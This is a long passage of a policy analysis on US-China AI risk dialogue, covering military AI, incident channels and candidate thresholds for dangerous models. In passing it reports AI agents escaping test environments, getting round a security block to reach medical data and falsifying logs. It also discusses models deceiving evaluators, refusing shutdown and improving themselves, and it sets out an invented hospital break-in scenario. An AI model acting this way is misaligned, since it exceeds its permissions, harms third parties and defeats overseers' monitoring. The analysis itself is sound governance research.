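All three wordings describe a ban, but the word "major" in the last two sets a threshold that nobody has defined. It could refer to the number of troops, the expected deaths or the risk of a wider war. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* makes this point and adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks how much human involvement is enough, and whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or only the operation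 as a whole.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an opponent does. Without clear limits on which decisions are reserved for people, he expects commanders under pressure to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A person would then take part in each decision but have little influence on it.

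American policy does not settle the matter either. Frudd reports that on 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The command is compatible with Bessent's third wording but hard to reconcile with his first. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability in the armed forces, but Congress has not passed them.

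### Has Beijing confirmed the military agreement?

China has not publicly confirmed the agreement. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting mentions AI risks and human control but no limits on military systems. VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Frudd's newspaper, The Epoch Times, asked the White House for more information and had received no reply when it published.

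After Lima, both governments published the same sentence on nuclear weapons, so each could hold the other to it. The Shenzhen agreement is known only from Bessent's description.

Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also issued a joint statement after a three-way meeting that week, which gave them an opportunity to put such a commitment in writing. The Korea Times's list of the statement's subjects includes United Nations reform, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts, but not AI. Russia may have been unwilling to include it, or the idea may have been too undeveloped for any of the three to propose.

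Xi may have agreed to the military point in conversation and seen no need to announce it, so China's silence is not a denial of Bessent's claim. The claim is close to what Chinese officials already say, because China's ambassador to the United Nations had argued in September that humans must keep the final decision in military matters. China's main readout from Lima also omitted points on AI risk that Beijing had accepted.

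Another plausible explanation is that Bessent described the military application of Xi's general call for human control as a specific agreement. That would fit Trump's remark that the leaders did not get into definitions. On present evidence, the agreement is best treated as an American account of an oral understanding, and China could disown most of it without contradicting anything it has published.

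In the same interview, Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He then claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". That is not true of every attack, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July used OpenAI models. The claim is also a poor basis for a shared threshold. China's minister of state security has named American models as risks to Chinese infrastructure, so the two governments would reach opposite conclusions if they judged danger by a model's nationality.

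### Has the dialogue met since?

United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next session. Their officials had met several times, in person and online, to settle the agenda and the participants, and preparations were still going through the trade mechanism. Abiri's essay in Caixin, published on 24 November, went beyond incidents to discuss what developers should have to do before releasing a system.

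No account of the 27 November meeting appears to have come out by early December, whereas Chinese media reported the September talks within a day and a ministry spokesman described them within the week. The delegations may have postponed the November meeting or held it quietly, as they did with part of the preparation. If they did meet, neither government seems to have announced a result.

It is also unclear who runs the incident channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but they cannot be on call around the clock for alerts about a runaway agent. Whoever responds would need the technical knowledge to judge whether a warning was real and the authority to make a company shut down a model.

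The Treasury's role makes this harder. Neither CAISI nor the NSA reports to Bessent. In China, the Cyberspace Administration is responsible for regulating AI, but the official who has described the dialogue is a Commerce Ministry spokesman. A warning from a laboratory in California might have to pass through four agencies before it reached anyone in China who could act on it.

### What is planned for Miami

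Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. By 4 December this was less certain. Trump told reporters that China and Russia would be represented in some way but did not say who would lead their delegations, according to RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?*

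Neither government has announced an AI agreement for the summit. The G20 itself is unlikely to write one, because the United States holds the presidency and wants a shorter agenda. Reuters, as relayed by the Greek site MyPortal in *ΗΠΑ: Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20*, reports that Washington expects delegations from 34 countries but has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Trump also opposes global rules for AI.

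A private meeting between the two presidents would be a better opportunity to explain "joint guardrails" or to put the military understanding in writing. It would also have to deal with trade, because the two countries' October 2025 truce expires on 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the summit. Sky News Arabia reports that they are already arguing over whether China has kept its promises on rare-earth supplies.

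## On which dangers do the two governments' texts agree?

The summits of 2026 produced no shared definition of a dangerous model, so the best evidence of agreement is what each government has written separately. Since 2023, both have named all eight dangers in the table, at least in some form. But the American texts on AI research automation and deception of evaluators are no longer in force, and cyberattack is the only danger for which both governments have set a level.

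For each danger, the table lists each government's highest-ranking current text on it. Where there is no current text, the table lists the one that lapsed.

| Danger | Strongest US text | Strongest Chinese text | Level at which something must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Lima readout, 2024; not legally binding | Lima readout, 2024; not legally binding | None needed, since the texts describe a ban |
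| Other military decisions | NSPM-11, 2026; presidential directive, in force | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023; proposal, not binding | None |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Action Plan, 2025; instructions to agencies, current | TC260's framework 2.0, 2025; guidance, since updated | None |
| Cyberattack | Executive Order 14409, 2026; in force | Cybersecurity incident reporting measures, 2025; regulation, in force | US: a classified level of ability, with no duty for developers. China: set amounts of damage, with a duty to report |
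| Use by terrorists and criminals | Executive Order 14409, 2026; in force | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023; proposal, not binding | None |
| Loss of control | NSPM-11, 2026; in force, but only for the government's own systems | Policy on AI agents, May 2026; issued by three agencies, current | None |
| Deception of evaluators | Executive Order 14110, 2023; revoked | TC260's framework 3.0, 2026; guidance, current | None |
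| AI research automation | NSM-25, 2024; presidential memorandum, rescinded | TC260's framework 3.0, 2026; guidance, current | None |

### Weapons, hackers and criminals

The two governments have published the same words on only one danger, nuclear command. On other military decisions, their texts cover different subjects. NSPM-11 requires American officials to be able to monitor and correct the AI systems they use. China's Initiative recommends only prudence, although Ambassador Fu said at the UN in September 2026 that humans must keep the final decision.

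A drone that picks its own target while an officer watches on a screen and can call it back meets the American requirement but probably not Fu's. An AI-guided missile that a general launches and nobody can recall meets Fu's but not the American one. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit would bring the two positions closer, but Beijing has not confirmed it. Fu's deputy, Sun Lei, explained China's caution more generally, as a way to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

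Both governments have named biological and chemical weapons as a danger, but they describe the danger differently. Geopolitechs reports that version 2.0 of TC260's framework lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Biden's order addressed AI that makes such weapons substantially easier for non-experts to build. A chatbot that recites a recipe from an old textbook spreads knowledge but may give little practical help, whereas a model that diagnoses a failed cell culture from a photograph gives a great deal, even if every fact it uses is public.

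Biden's wording does not clearly cover help for trained scientists, though such cases arise. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use its Claude model for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The AI Action Plan covers such cases because it directs CAISI to evaluate the risk of weapons development in general, but it does not specify how much help is too much.

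The two governments come closest to agreeing on cyberattacks. In the United States, whether officials can designate a model a covered frontier model depends on its "advanced cyber capabilities" (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). The 2026 framework from China's TC260 describes similar abilities, citing research and tests in which advanced models carried out multi-step simulated attacks on their own, got past the limits of their test environments and connected to outside networks.

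But the US sets its threshold by what a model can do, while China sets its threshold by how much damage an incident has caused. If a very capable model breaks into every practice network and harms nobody, the NSA will want to see it, but Chinese network operators have nothing to report. A Chinese operator must report the theft of a million people's personal data even if the criminal used a weak, outdated model that will not interest the NSA.

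The White House has also been reluctant to present its cyber capability level as a limit on anyone. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), it denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight "government overreach". A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask whether the United States has a cyber threshold or only a list of models it wants to examine.

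Misuse by terrorists and criminals is probably the easiest danger for both governments to condemn. China named both groups in its 2023 Initiative, and Bessent has cited non-state actors as a subject the two sides need to discuss, according to The Indian Express. The analyst Poe Zhao told the newspaper that this kind of misuse was among the most practical starting points for cooperation. However, this category describes only the user. The two governments would still have to agree on which AI systems are powerful enough to keep from terrorists, and on who counts as a terrorist.

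### Loss of control and deception

Chinese texts on loss of control have become more alarming every year. In its 2024 text, TC260 could not rule out that a future AI system might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come first. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website later described such risks as a threat to human survival.

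Version 3.0 continues this trend by calling for active research into common norms for handling "catastrophic" AI risks, and for timely action against dangers to human survival. This wording implies that TC260 does not think adequate norms exist yet. But the same opening chapter makes innovation and development the "first priority", so the warnings are not a case for slowing down.

American texts now address runaway AI less than they did. Biden's order has been revoked, NSPM-11 covers only systems that the government uses, and the White House accord is voluntary. Chinese texts now address the danger more than American ones do, which reverses the impression that American officials took from Geneva in 2024.

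TC260 also describes models deceiving their evaluators, which the current US texts do not name. This behavior could come under "alignment" in the White House accord, since developers do not intend their models to do this. But a company could monitor alignment by asking the model questions and trusting its answers, a method that a deceptive model would exploit.

Both governments have reason to worry about AI models escaping from tests, because models from both countries have done so. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, and in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

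### AI research automation

The October 2024 memorandum NSM-25 contains the clearest US text on this danger, a line about testing whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026.

No public text has replaced that line. NSPM-11 has no list of dangerous abilities, and the AI Action Plan's list covers only cyberattacks and weapons. The June order is about software vulnerabilities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the government, developers and infrastructure companies work together to find and fix them. Companies that sign the White House accord promise to monitor capabilities in areas "like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Adding AI research to that list is optional.

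The confidential testing framework is harder to judge. CBS News points out that outsiders cannot tell what standards the government has set for companies, or whether the companies are disclosing new breakthroughs. So officials might be asking developers how much of their research AI now does, but that question would go beyond the cyber abilities named in the June order, and developers would not have to answer it.

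CBS News reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to go further and support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request is good evidence that people who build AI systems are concerned, but it is not a US government position. The White House has continued to press for American dominance in AI.

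The main Chinese text is a sentence in the preface to version 3.0. In it, TC260 describes a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn and improve by themselves, and calls for "attention and vigilance" in case the technology develops beyond what humans can foresee and control.

The first part of that TC260 sentence claims more than NSM-25 does. NSM-25 told officials to test for an ability without claiming that any model had it, while TC260 presents self-acceleration as already visible. TC260's claim is also stronger than the one in its 2025 version, which described a leap in intelligence only as a possibility. The second part is much weaker. The Chinese sentence has no subject, so it does not specify whether developers, regulators or the public should be vigilant, or what they should do if they notice something.

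The two texts also describe different dangers. The table applies a literal reading of each to five invented cases.

| What the model does | NSM-25, 2024 | TC260's preface, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gets better at mathematics by practicing on problems it wrote itself | Not covered | Arguably covered, as learning by itself |
| Builds a translation system without human help | Not covered | Doubtful, because the model does not improve itself |
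| Builds a system that can attack banks but cannot build anything | Covered | Not covered as self-improvement |
| Builds a successor that is better at AI research but has no other dangerous ability | Not covered | Covered |
| Builds a successor that is better at both AI research and hacking | Covered | Covered |

The fourth case is the most important because it could make AI development as a whole much faster. TC260 had it in mind, but NSM-25, read strictly, leaves it out. An American official could answer that a successor good at AI research would soon learn to hack as well, so the fourth case would in practice become the fifth. That is plausible, but officials who waited for the hacking ability to appear would learn about the acceleration late.

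Neither text sets a milestone, meaning an observable event that triggers a duty. A milestone might, for example, require a developer to inform its government once AI systems had planned and run half of its experiments in a month, or once a model had trained a better successor with no human help. TC260's test is whether technology will exceed human foresight and control. This can't be observed in the same way, because people usually discover a failure of foresight afterwards.

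The lack of a milestone matters because self-improvement could move faster than officials. Suppose a developer needs twelve months to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it, down to a minimum of six weeks. New models would appear after 12, 18, 21, 22.5 and 24 months. A regulator that reviewed the industry once a year would see one new model at its first review and four more at its second. TC260 has published a new version of its framework every September since 2024, so "attention and vigilance" at that pace would be too slow in this case. Real progress might be much slower, because chips, electricity and long experiments take time, but a government would need a milestone to know which case it was in.

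Both governments have named the automation of AI research as a danger, but their explicit warnings were never in force at the same time. China published its clearest warning about three months after the United States rescinded its own. Neither government has defined the point at which anyone must act. In The Indian Express, Zhao describes a proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic for checkpoints that would activate when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities, but he adds that it is not current US regulation.

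### What systematic comparisons have found

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough published comparison of US and Chinese texts. The researchers, some of them at the University of Oxford, collected 44 documents in April 2024 (30 Chinese and 14 American), including company policies as well as government texts. They read each document in its original language and sorted 430 quotations by the risk or governance method described.

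The researchers found considerable overlap on the reliability of AI systems and whether people can understand how they work, but less on the dangers in the table. According to the summary in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), American AI companies defined dangerous capabilities and tested for them, while Chinese companies acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically.

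These findings give a useful picture of early 2024 but are now partly out of date. The researchers collected their documents before TC260 published any version of its framework, before the Lima summit and before Trump revoked Biden's order. Since then, Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for extreme risks and DeepSeek has published its own risk levels. Researchers using the same method today would probably find more Chinese text on dangerous capabilities and less American government text in force.

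Another limit of sorting quotations by topic is that it shows whether two governments discuss the same subject, but not whether they would act on the same event. A Chinese passage on the spread of weapons knowledge and an American passage on help for non-experts could both go under "weapons", although the two passages would apply differently to the textbook recipe and the failed cell culture.

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Wasil and Durgin compiled public statements by leaders in both countries and found concern in each about loss of control and "intelligence explosions", a common name for runaway self-improvement. This suggests that recursive self-improvement was a familiar idea in both countries before TC260 wrote about it. However, these statements carry less weight than official texts, and a leader can worry about a danger without wanting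 to regulate it.

ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* surveyed veterans of official US–China dialogues and people in current unofficial talks. They rated twelve possible topics from one to five on criteria that included how feasible progress would be. These ratings can differ from the agreement visible in the governments' texts, because a government may share a concern about a danger and still distrust the proposed remedy. According to the article, China may see proposals for AI deals as a covert attempt to contain it.

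A newer and broader study, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), used 22 indicators to score how well 24 countries had prepared for advanced AI, based on public information up to 31 August 2026. The conference is an international organization based in Beijing, and Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

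The study measures preparation rather than agreement, and it excludes military AI, but its definitions are still interesting because experts from Chinese state institutes and companies contributed to it. It treats loss of control, deception and self-replication as catastrophic risks, and recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse. According to its disclaimer, it does not represent any country's position, and no leading American AI developer is listed as a contributor. It shows that influential Chinese specialists are comfortable with capability thresholds, but not that the Chinese government is.

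In Outlook India, Brian Tse of Concordia AI says that Chinese and American experts broadly agree on what the risks are but differ more in how they frame and rank them. The commentary in OhmyNews is more pessimistic about agreement between the governments, arguing that the United States fears technology escaping human control, while China fears it escaping the order of state and society. As evidence, it cites the political dangers in TC260's framework, such as "cognitive warfare" and content that threatens official ideology.

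That contrast is overstated. TC260 also describes models that refuse to shut down, which is a concern about technology escaping human control, and the US AI Action Plan directs CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. But the commentary is right that the same word can refer to different threats, and "control" is the best example.

### Human control over what?

"Human control" may mean control over a weapon, an AI model or the company that runs it. The Lima readouts apply the phrase to the decision to use nuclear weapons, while NSPM-11 is about control of particular AI systems. Under China's May 2026 policy on AI agents, users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say, according to Outlook India. Xi and TC260 apply the phrase to AI as a whole, and would maintain control through laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which states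 use on companies as well as on AI systems.

A system can be under one kind of control and not another. Suppose an agent in China obeys its user's every instruction, including one to spread banned political messages. The user has full control of the agent, but a Chinese regulator would conclude that the company had lost control of its service. Now suppose a company hides nothing from inspectors, but its experimental model disables its own shutdown command. Nobody controls the model, even though the state controls the company. If both governments promised to "keep AI under human control", American officials might think mainly of the second case, while Chinese officials could have either in mind.

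The Chinese word for "controllable" may also cover independence from foreign suppliers. TC260's framework calls for AI to be "safe and controllable" and lists foreign export controls as a safety risk. A Chinese official could therefore regard a model that follows every instruction as less than fully controllable if it ran on chips that Washington could stop supplying, while an American negotiator would call that a trade dispute.

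Careful summaries can also change what the phrase applies to. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), on the Oxford Martin School's website, says that the two countries agreed to limit the use of AI in control systems for nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use those weapons.

Even if both governments meant control over a model, they would still have to agree on whose control counts. Suppose an American company's agent gets into the network of a hospital in Chongqing, and engineers in California can stop it at any time. The engineers could truthfully say that the agent is under human control, but the hospital's staff, who cannot stop it, would disagree.

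## What form of threshold could each government accept?

The incident trigger is the only one of the four forms of threshold that both governments have taken practical steps toward. In September 2026 they announced a channel for AI incidents, although neither has published a list of which incidents qualify. Each of the other three forms has drawn support from only one government. The US once used a compute threshold and now uses a capability test, while China prefers to grade risk.

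### A compute number

A numerical threshold such as 10^26 operations means the same in English and Chinese, which no one can claim of "control" or "safety". The 2023 US executive order used such a threshold and two American states still do, but China's international proposals and its Interim Measures contain none.

Compute is a poor measure of danger, and a shared compute threshold would also affect the two countries unequally. Chinese developers are short of computing power, as Daniel Remler told the Los Angeles Times, so a threshold near the frontier would apply mainly to American companies. Washington would tell Beijing about the largest American training runs and learn little in return.

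China might accept a numerical threshold as harmless now, then find within a few years that it applies to Chinese companies just as they catch up. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes an estimate that the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that is no longer short of compute.

Distillation, or training a new model on an existing model's answers, causes a different problem. It costs far less than training a model from scratch. The Los Angeles Times reports that in April 2026 the White House issued a memo accusing Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models and of stripping out the models' security protocols. The memo did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this.

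Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a Chinese company reproduces most of its hacking ability by distilling it with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A shared threshold of 10^26 would require a report on the original but not on the copy, which has fewer safeguards but used only 4% of the threshold compute. The two governments could agree to count the original's compute toward the copy. But the Chinese company would then have to declare whose model it had distilled, which would amount to confirming the American accusation.

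### A capability test

Bessent expects the two countries to exchange testing methods, and China's 2025 Action Plan favors recognizing other countries' safety assessments. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to keep the dialogue to a modest comparison of technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, without negotiation. This would make the talks easier to sustain, but comparing practices doesn't set a threshold.

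A shared threshold would also require governments to disclose results, which are valuable intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former American officials' view that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can see this too. If Beijing announced that a new model had broken into thirteen of the twenty practice networks in the earlier example, it would warn the Americans of a danger but also show them how good Chinese hacking tools had become.

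Two honest governments could get different results from the same model. Suppose a model has an 8% chance of breaking into a particular network each time it tries. An American tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while a Chinese tester who allows twenty independent attempts will record at least one success about 81% of the time (1 − 0.92^20 ≈ 0.81). A pass mark would be meaningless unless the governments agreed on the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and whether testers switch off its safeguards.

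### Graded levels and Liu Chong's argument

Liu Chong has proposed that the two countries manage AI risk by levels. He directs a research center on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security. His proposal appeared days after the September summit, according to the South Korean outlet Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (2026), which credits the South China Morning Post.

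Liu starts from the speed of the technology. AI changes so fast, he argues, that nobody can draw a clear line between safe and unsafe systems and expect it to last. Instead of abstract "red lines", he wants a dynamic system in which the response becomes stronger or weaker as the risk changes. Officials, companies and researchers in both countries would first need common terms, and he suggests questions for them to settle:

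- How much autonomous behavior by an AI system is dangerous?
- Which actions by a model count as a security incident?
- At what point should a growing risk lead developers to slow or stop training?

The proposal would not require either country to change its industrial policy or share core technology or model parameters, and the arrangement is meant to survive even if competition gets worse. But Liu also says that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks because many of the most advanced American models are closed, and Washington would probably object to that part first.

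Some of the groundwork exists. According to Tsinghua CISS, Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held fourteen rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terms. A list of equivalent terms would be enough, so the two governments don't need identical vocabulary. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that in September China's Foreign Ministry kept its own wording on super intelligence but said that it "respects the US side's wording."

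An American proposal, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), resembles Liu's in this respect. It recommends establishing a way to define urgent safety concerns. On the Chinese side, CISS suggests organizing the talks around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks, the categories used in the International AI Safety Report. These categories are a sensible agenda, but they don't rank risks by severity. "Malfunction" covers both a hotel chatbot that gives the wrong breakfast time and an agent that disables its own shutdown command.

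The main objection to Liu's approach is that without fixed criteria for the levels, either government can deny that a model has reached one. Suppose the two states agree that developers must pause training at level three, "serious loss of control". A model in Hangzhou then copies itself to another of its developer's servers. American officials say this is level three, but Chinese officials say it is level two because the model never left the company's control. The text supports both readings, and the developer would lose months of work in a pause. Harding doesn't discuss Liu's plan, but he warns American officials to be skeptical of any guardrails that nobody can enforce or verify, and undefined levels would be an example.

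Chinese scholars have described the same difficulty. Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论*, an article from Peking University, argues that when states perceive different levels of risk, their willingness to cooperate and their safety measures also differ. Dong Ting (2025), in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?*, writes that countries and companies now compete internationally to define AI risk, each promoting the account that suits it. Dong considers this competition necessary for learning about an uncertain technology. That view is fair for research, but it is less reassuring if the definition determines whose training run must stop.

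In a September essay, the minister of state security, whose ministry oversees Liu's think tank, listed six main risks from AI, including threats to China's political regime, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, gives the example of AI networks that produce persuasive, human-sounding discourse so cheaply that they could threaten the Communist Party's leadership. A Chinese official might put such a system in the highest level, while an American official might consider its output ordinary political speech.

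Liu is right that no line will last forever, but criteria with an expiry date would avoid that problem. The two governments could define level three for one year as any unauthorized copy of a model outside the computers its developer has approved for a test, and then revise the wording. The Hangzhou model would clearly meet that definition. Liu's third question, on when to slow or stop training, also needs a specific answer, because a developer cannot follow an instruction to stop "when the risk is high".

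### An incident trigger

An incident trigger would not limit anyone's training or require either government to publish test scores. It also fits what officials in both countries have requested. In a July 2026 speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for emergency response systems. The United States has proposed a notification mechanism for certain AI-related national security incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

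Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the possible subjects Bessent has named for joint protocols include uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. An agent's escape is a workable trigger because it happens at a particular time. The spread of a capability is much harder to report because it may happen over months as people download a model and learn to use it.

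The idea also has support at Liu's think tank, CICIR, where Li Yan heads the institute for technology and cybersecurity. Li's essay *中美AI博弈*, written for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, recommends that the two countries notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. Li also approves of "red lines", the term Liu avoids. But Li's red lines would limit how intensely states compete, not what a model may do, so the two proposals are compatible.

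It isn't clear whether the channel is working yet. In CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report of 5 October, Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who chairs the Asia Society, said he understood that the channel was already running. Five weeks later, according to Sputnik, Bessent still described the two governments as establishing it. Bessent's account deserves more weight because it is later and he is the official in charge.

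#### Which incidents would count?

Three experts interviewed by VOA offered different answers. As noted earlier, Paul Triolo's trigger is unauthorized access by an autonomous agent to a target in the United States or China, and Kyle Chan's is serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided incidents by cause, separating accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

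The table applies each answer to four cases. The first two are known break-ins by OpenAI agents. The third comes from CCTV, which cites a CNN report about the US military, and the fourth is invented.

| Case | Triolo: unauthorized access | Chan: serious harm | Sisson: research accident or deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face during a safety exercise | Yes | Probably not | Yes, as unexpected behavior in research |
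| An agent enters an Australian government health portal | No, because it is in neither country | Probably not | Depends on whether the agent's task counts as research |
| A chatbot wrongly reports nuclear material on a merchant ship, and US forces prepare to board | No | No, because an officer checked in time | Neither |
| A criminal in Texas uses a Chinese model to shut down a power station in Ohio | Only if an autonomous agent did it | Yes | Yes, as a deliberate attack |

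None of the three answers covers the ship, although a mistaken boarding could have caused a confrontation between states. The military crisis channel would be better suited to that kind of error, but officials would have to know that AI had caused it.

Triolo's trigger is the easiest to apply because it does not depend on damage or motive, but it could produce too many notices. If American companies ran a million agents a day and one in 100,000 entered a site without permission, Washington would have to send Beijing ten notices a day, and a serious one could go unread. Chan's trigger would remove most of these notices, but it would also remove notices of near misses.

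Sisson's division helps governments decide who should handle an incident. She said that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, communication should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. The division is harder to use as a trigger, because investigators may need weeks to establish whether an attack was deliberate. Neither government would report an attack by its own intelligence services, so in practice the second group would cover only attacks by criminals and terrorists.

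A workable trigger could combine two of these answers. Governments would notify each other of any unauthorized entry into places on a short list, such as hospitals, power grids and banks, even if it caused no harm. They would report entries elsewhere only if the harm was serious.

#### What each state needs at home

Neither government yet meets Triolo's condition that major AI companies first report serious incidents at home. He also expected the work to need dedicated technical staff, at either existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

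The US federal government imposes no general duty to report AI incidents. China's incident rules apply to the operator of the damaged network, not to the AI developer, whose records would best explain what happened.

A notice can also reveal secrets. Suppose an American agent enters a Chinese hospital's computer systems through an unknown flaw in software that American hospitals use too. A useful warning would describe the flaw so the Chinese hospital could fix it, but Chinese hackers could use that description to attack American hospitals before they installed a fix. Triolo said the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how both sides protect sensitive information.

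Regular contact would help officials with such cases. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body with a narrow scope and regular meetings. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) calls for the two governments to develop a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who already know each other could ask each other informally about a doubtful incident instead of arguing over whether it meets the definition.

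### One break-in under all four forms

Suppose a company in California trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. On 4 May the model breaks into eleven of the twenty practice networks, exceeding the threshold of ten. On 18 May, during another test, an agent built on the model leaves its test environment and enters a Chongqing hospital's network. It copies 300,000 patients' files and alters the logs to hide its activity. VOA reports that the agents at Hugging Face also falsified logs.

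On 20 May the hospital's engineers notice unusual traffic, but they can trace it only to a rented server in Singapore. On 23 May the company discovers the break-in from its own records and tells the US government the same day. Suppose also the United States has promised to notify China within a day of learning that a model or event has crossed a shared threshold, and that the company reports its test results promptly.

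| Shared threshold | Must the US notify China? | When | Whose evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | No | Never | The company's compute calculation |
| Ten of twenty practice networks | Yes | By 5 May | The company's test results |
| A risk level without fixed criteria | Only if US officials decide that it applies | No fixed date | The officials' own assessment |
| Unauthorized access by an agent | Yes | By 24 May | The company's records |
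| Serious harm | Probably not, because treatment continues | If treatment later stops, within a day of US officials learning of it | Mainly the hospital's records |

The capability test gives the only warning before the break-in, thirteen days ahead. China would learn that a dangerous model existed, but not that a hospital in Chongqing was at risk. The test would also fail to give this warning if the model hid its ability.

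Under the graded system, the model might have a low grade until 18 May, because it is still in testing and has no customers. American officials could raise the grade afterwards or decide that one theft of files did not justify raising it.

The trigger based on unauthorized access is met six days after the theft, but the hospital then learns what its own engineers cannot find out. The engineers know that somebody entered their network from Singapore, but only the company knows that the intruder was an AI agent, which files it copied and whether it is still running.

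If the duty began with the break-in, the deadline would be 19 May, before anyone knew of the incident. Starting with discovery is more realistic, but it gives more time to companies that check their records less often. The two states could reduce this problem by requiring companies to inspect their agents' records daily during tests.

No announced commitment would have required the United States to notify China in this case. The example resembles a real incident. According to CCTV, an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data in June 2026 when a security system blocked it. The agent found another way into the data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologized publicly on 28 September.

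If a company in Hangzhou were testing the agent and the hospital were in Ohio, neither the Interim Measures nor China's network incident rules would require the company to report the break-in, so the Chinese government might learn of it from the United States.

### Why each government resists limits

The main reason stated in Washington, which Trump repeated in November, is the fear of losing a lead. Shortly before the May summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave "almost no support" to formal talks with China on AI governance because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race. Within days the two governments agreed to hold talks, but the concern about the race remains. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a discussion covered by VOA that China is close enough behind to believe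 it can catch up. He thought the September results might already be near the most that the relationship could bear.

Some Americans also distrust the bargaining itself. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind, and cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization as an example. An American official who expects a repeat will be wary of any threshold with easier terms for the country with less compute.

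Beijing's reason is that it suspects the United States of trying to contain it, which Sullivan described as the fear of a trap. China's Foreign Ministry says it will take part in the dialogue on the basis of respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak. China can also argue, as the Los Angeles Times notes, that the American race toward artificial general intelligence is creating the danger. If Chinese companies do concentrate on applications instead, a limit on the most advanced models should restrict China less than the United States, unless Chinese leaders want to build such models later.

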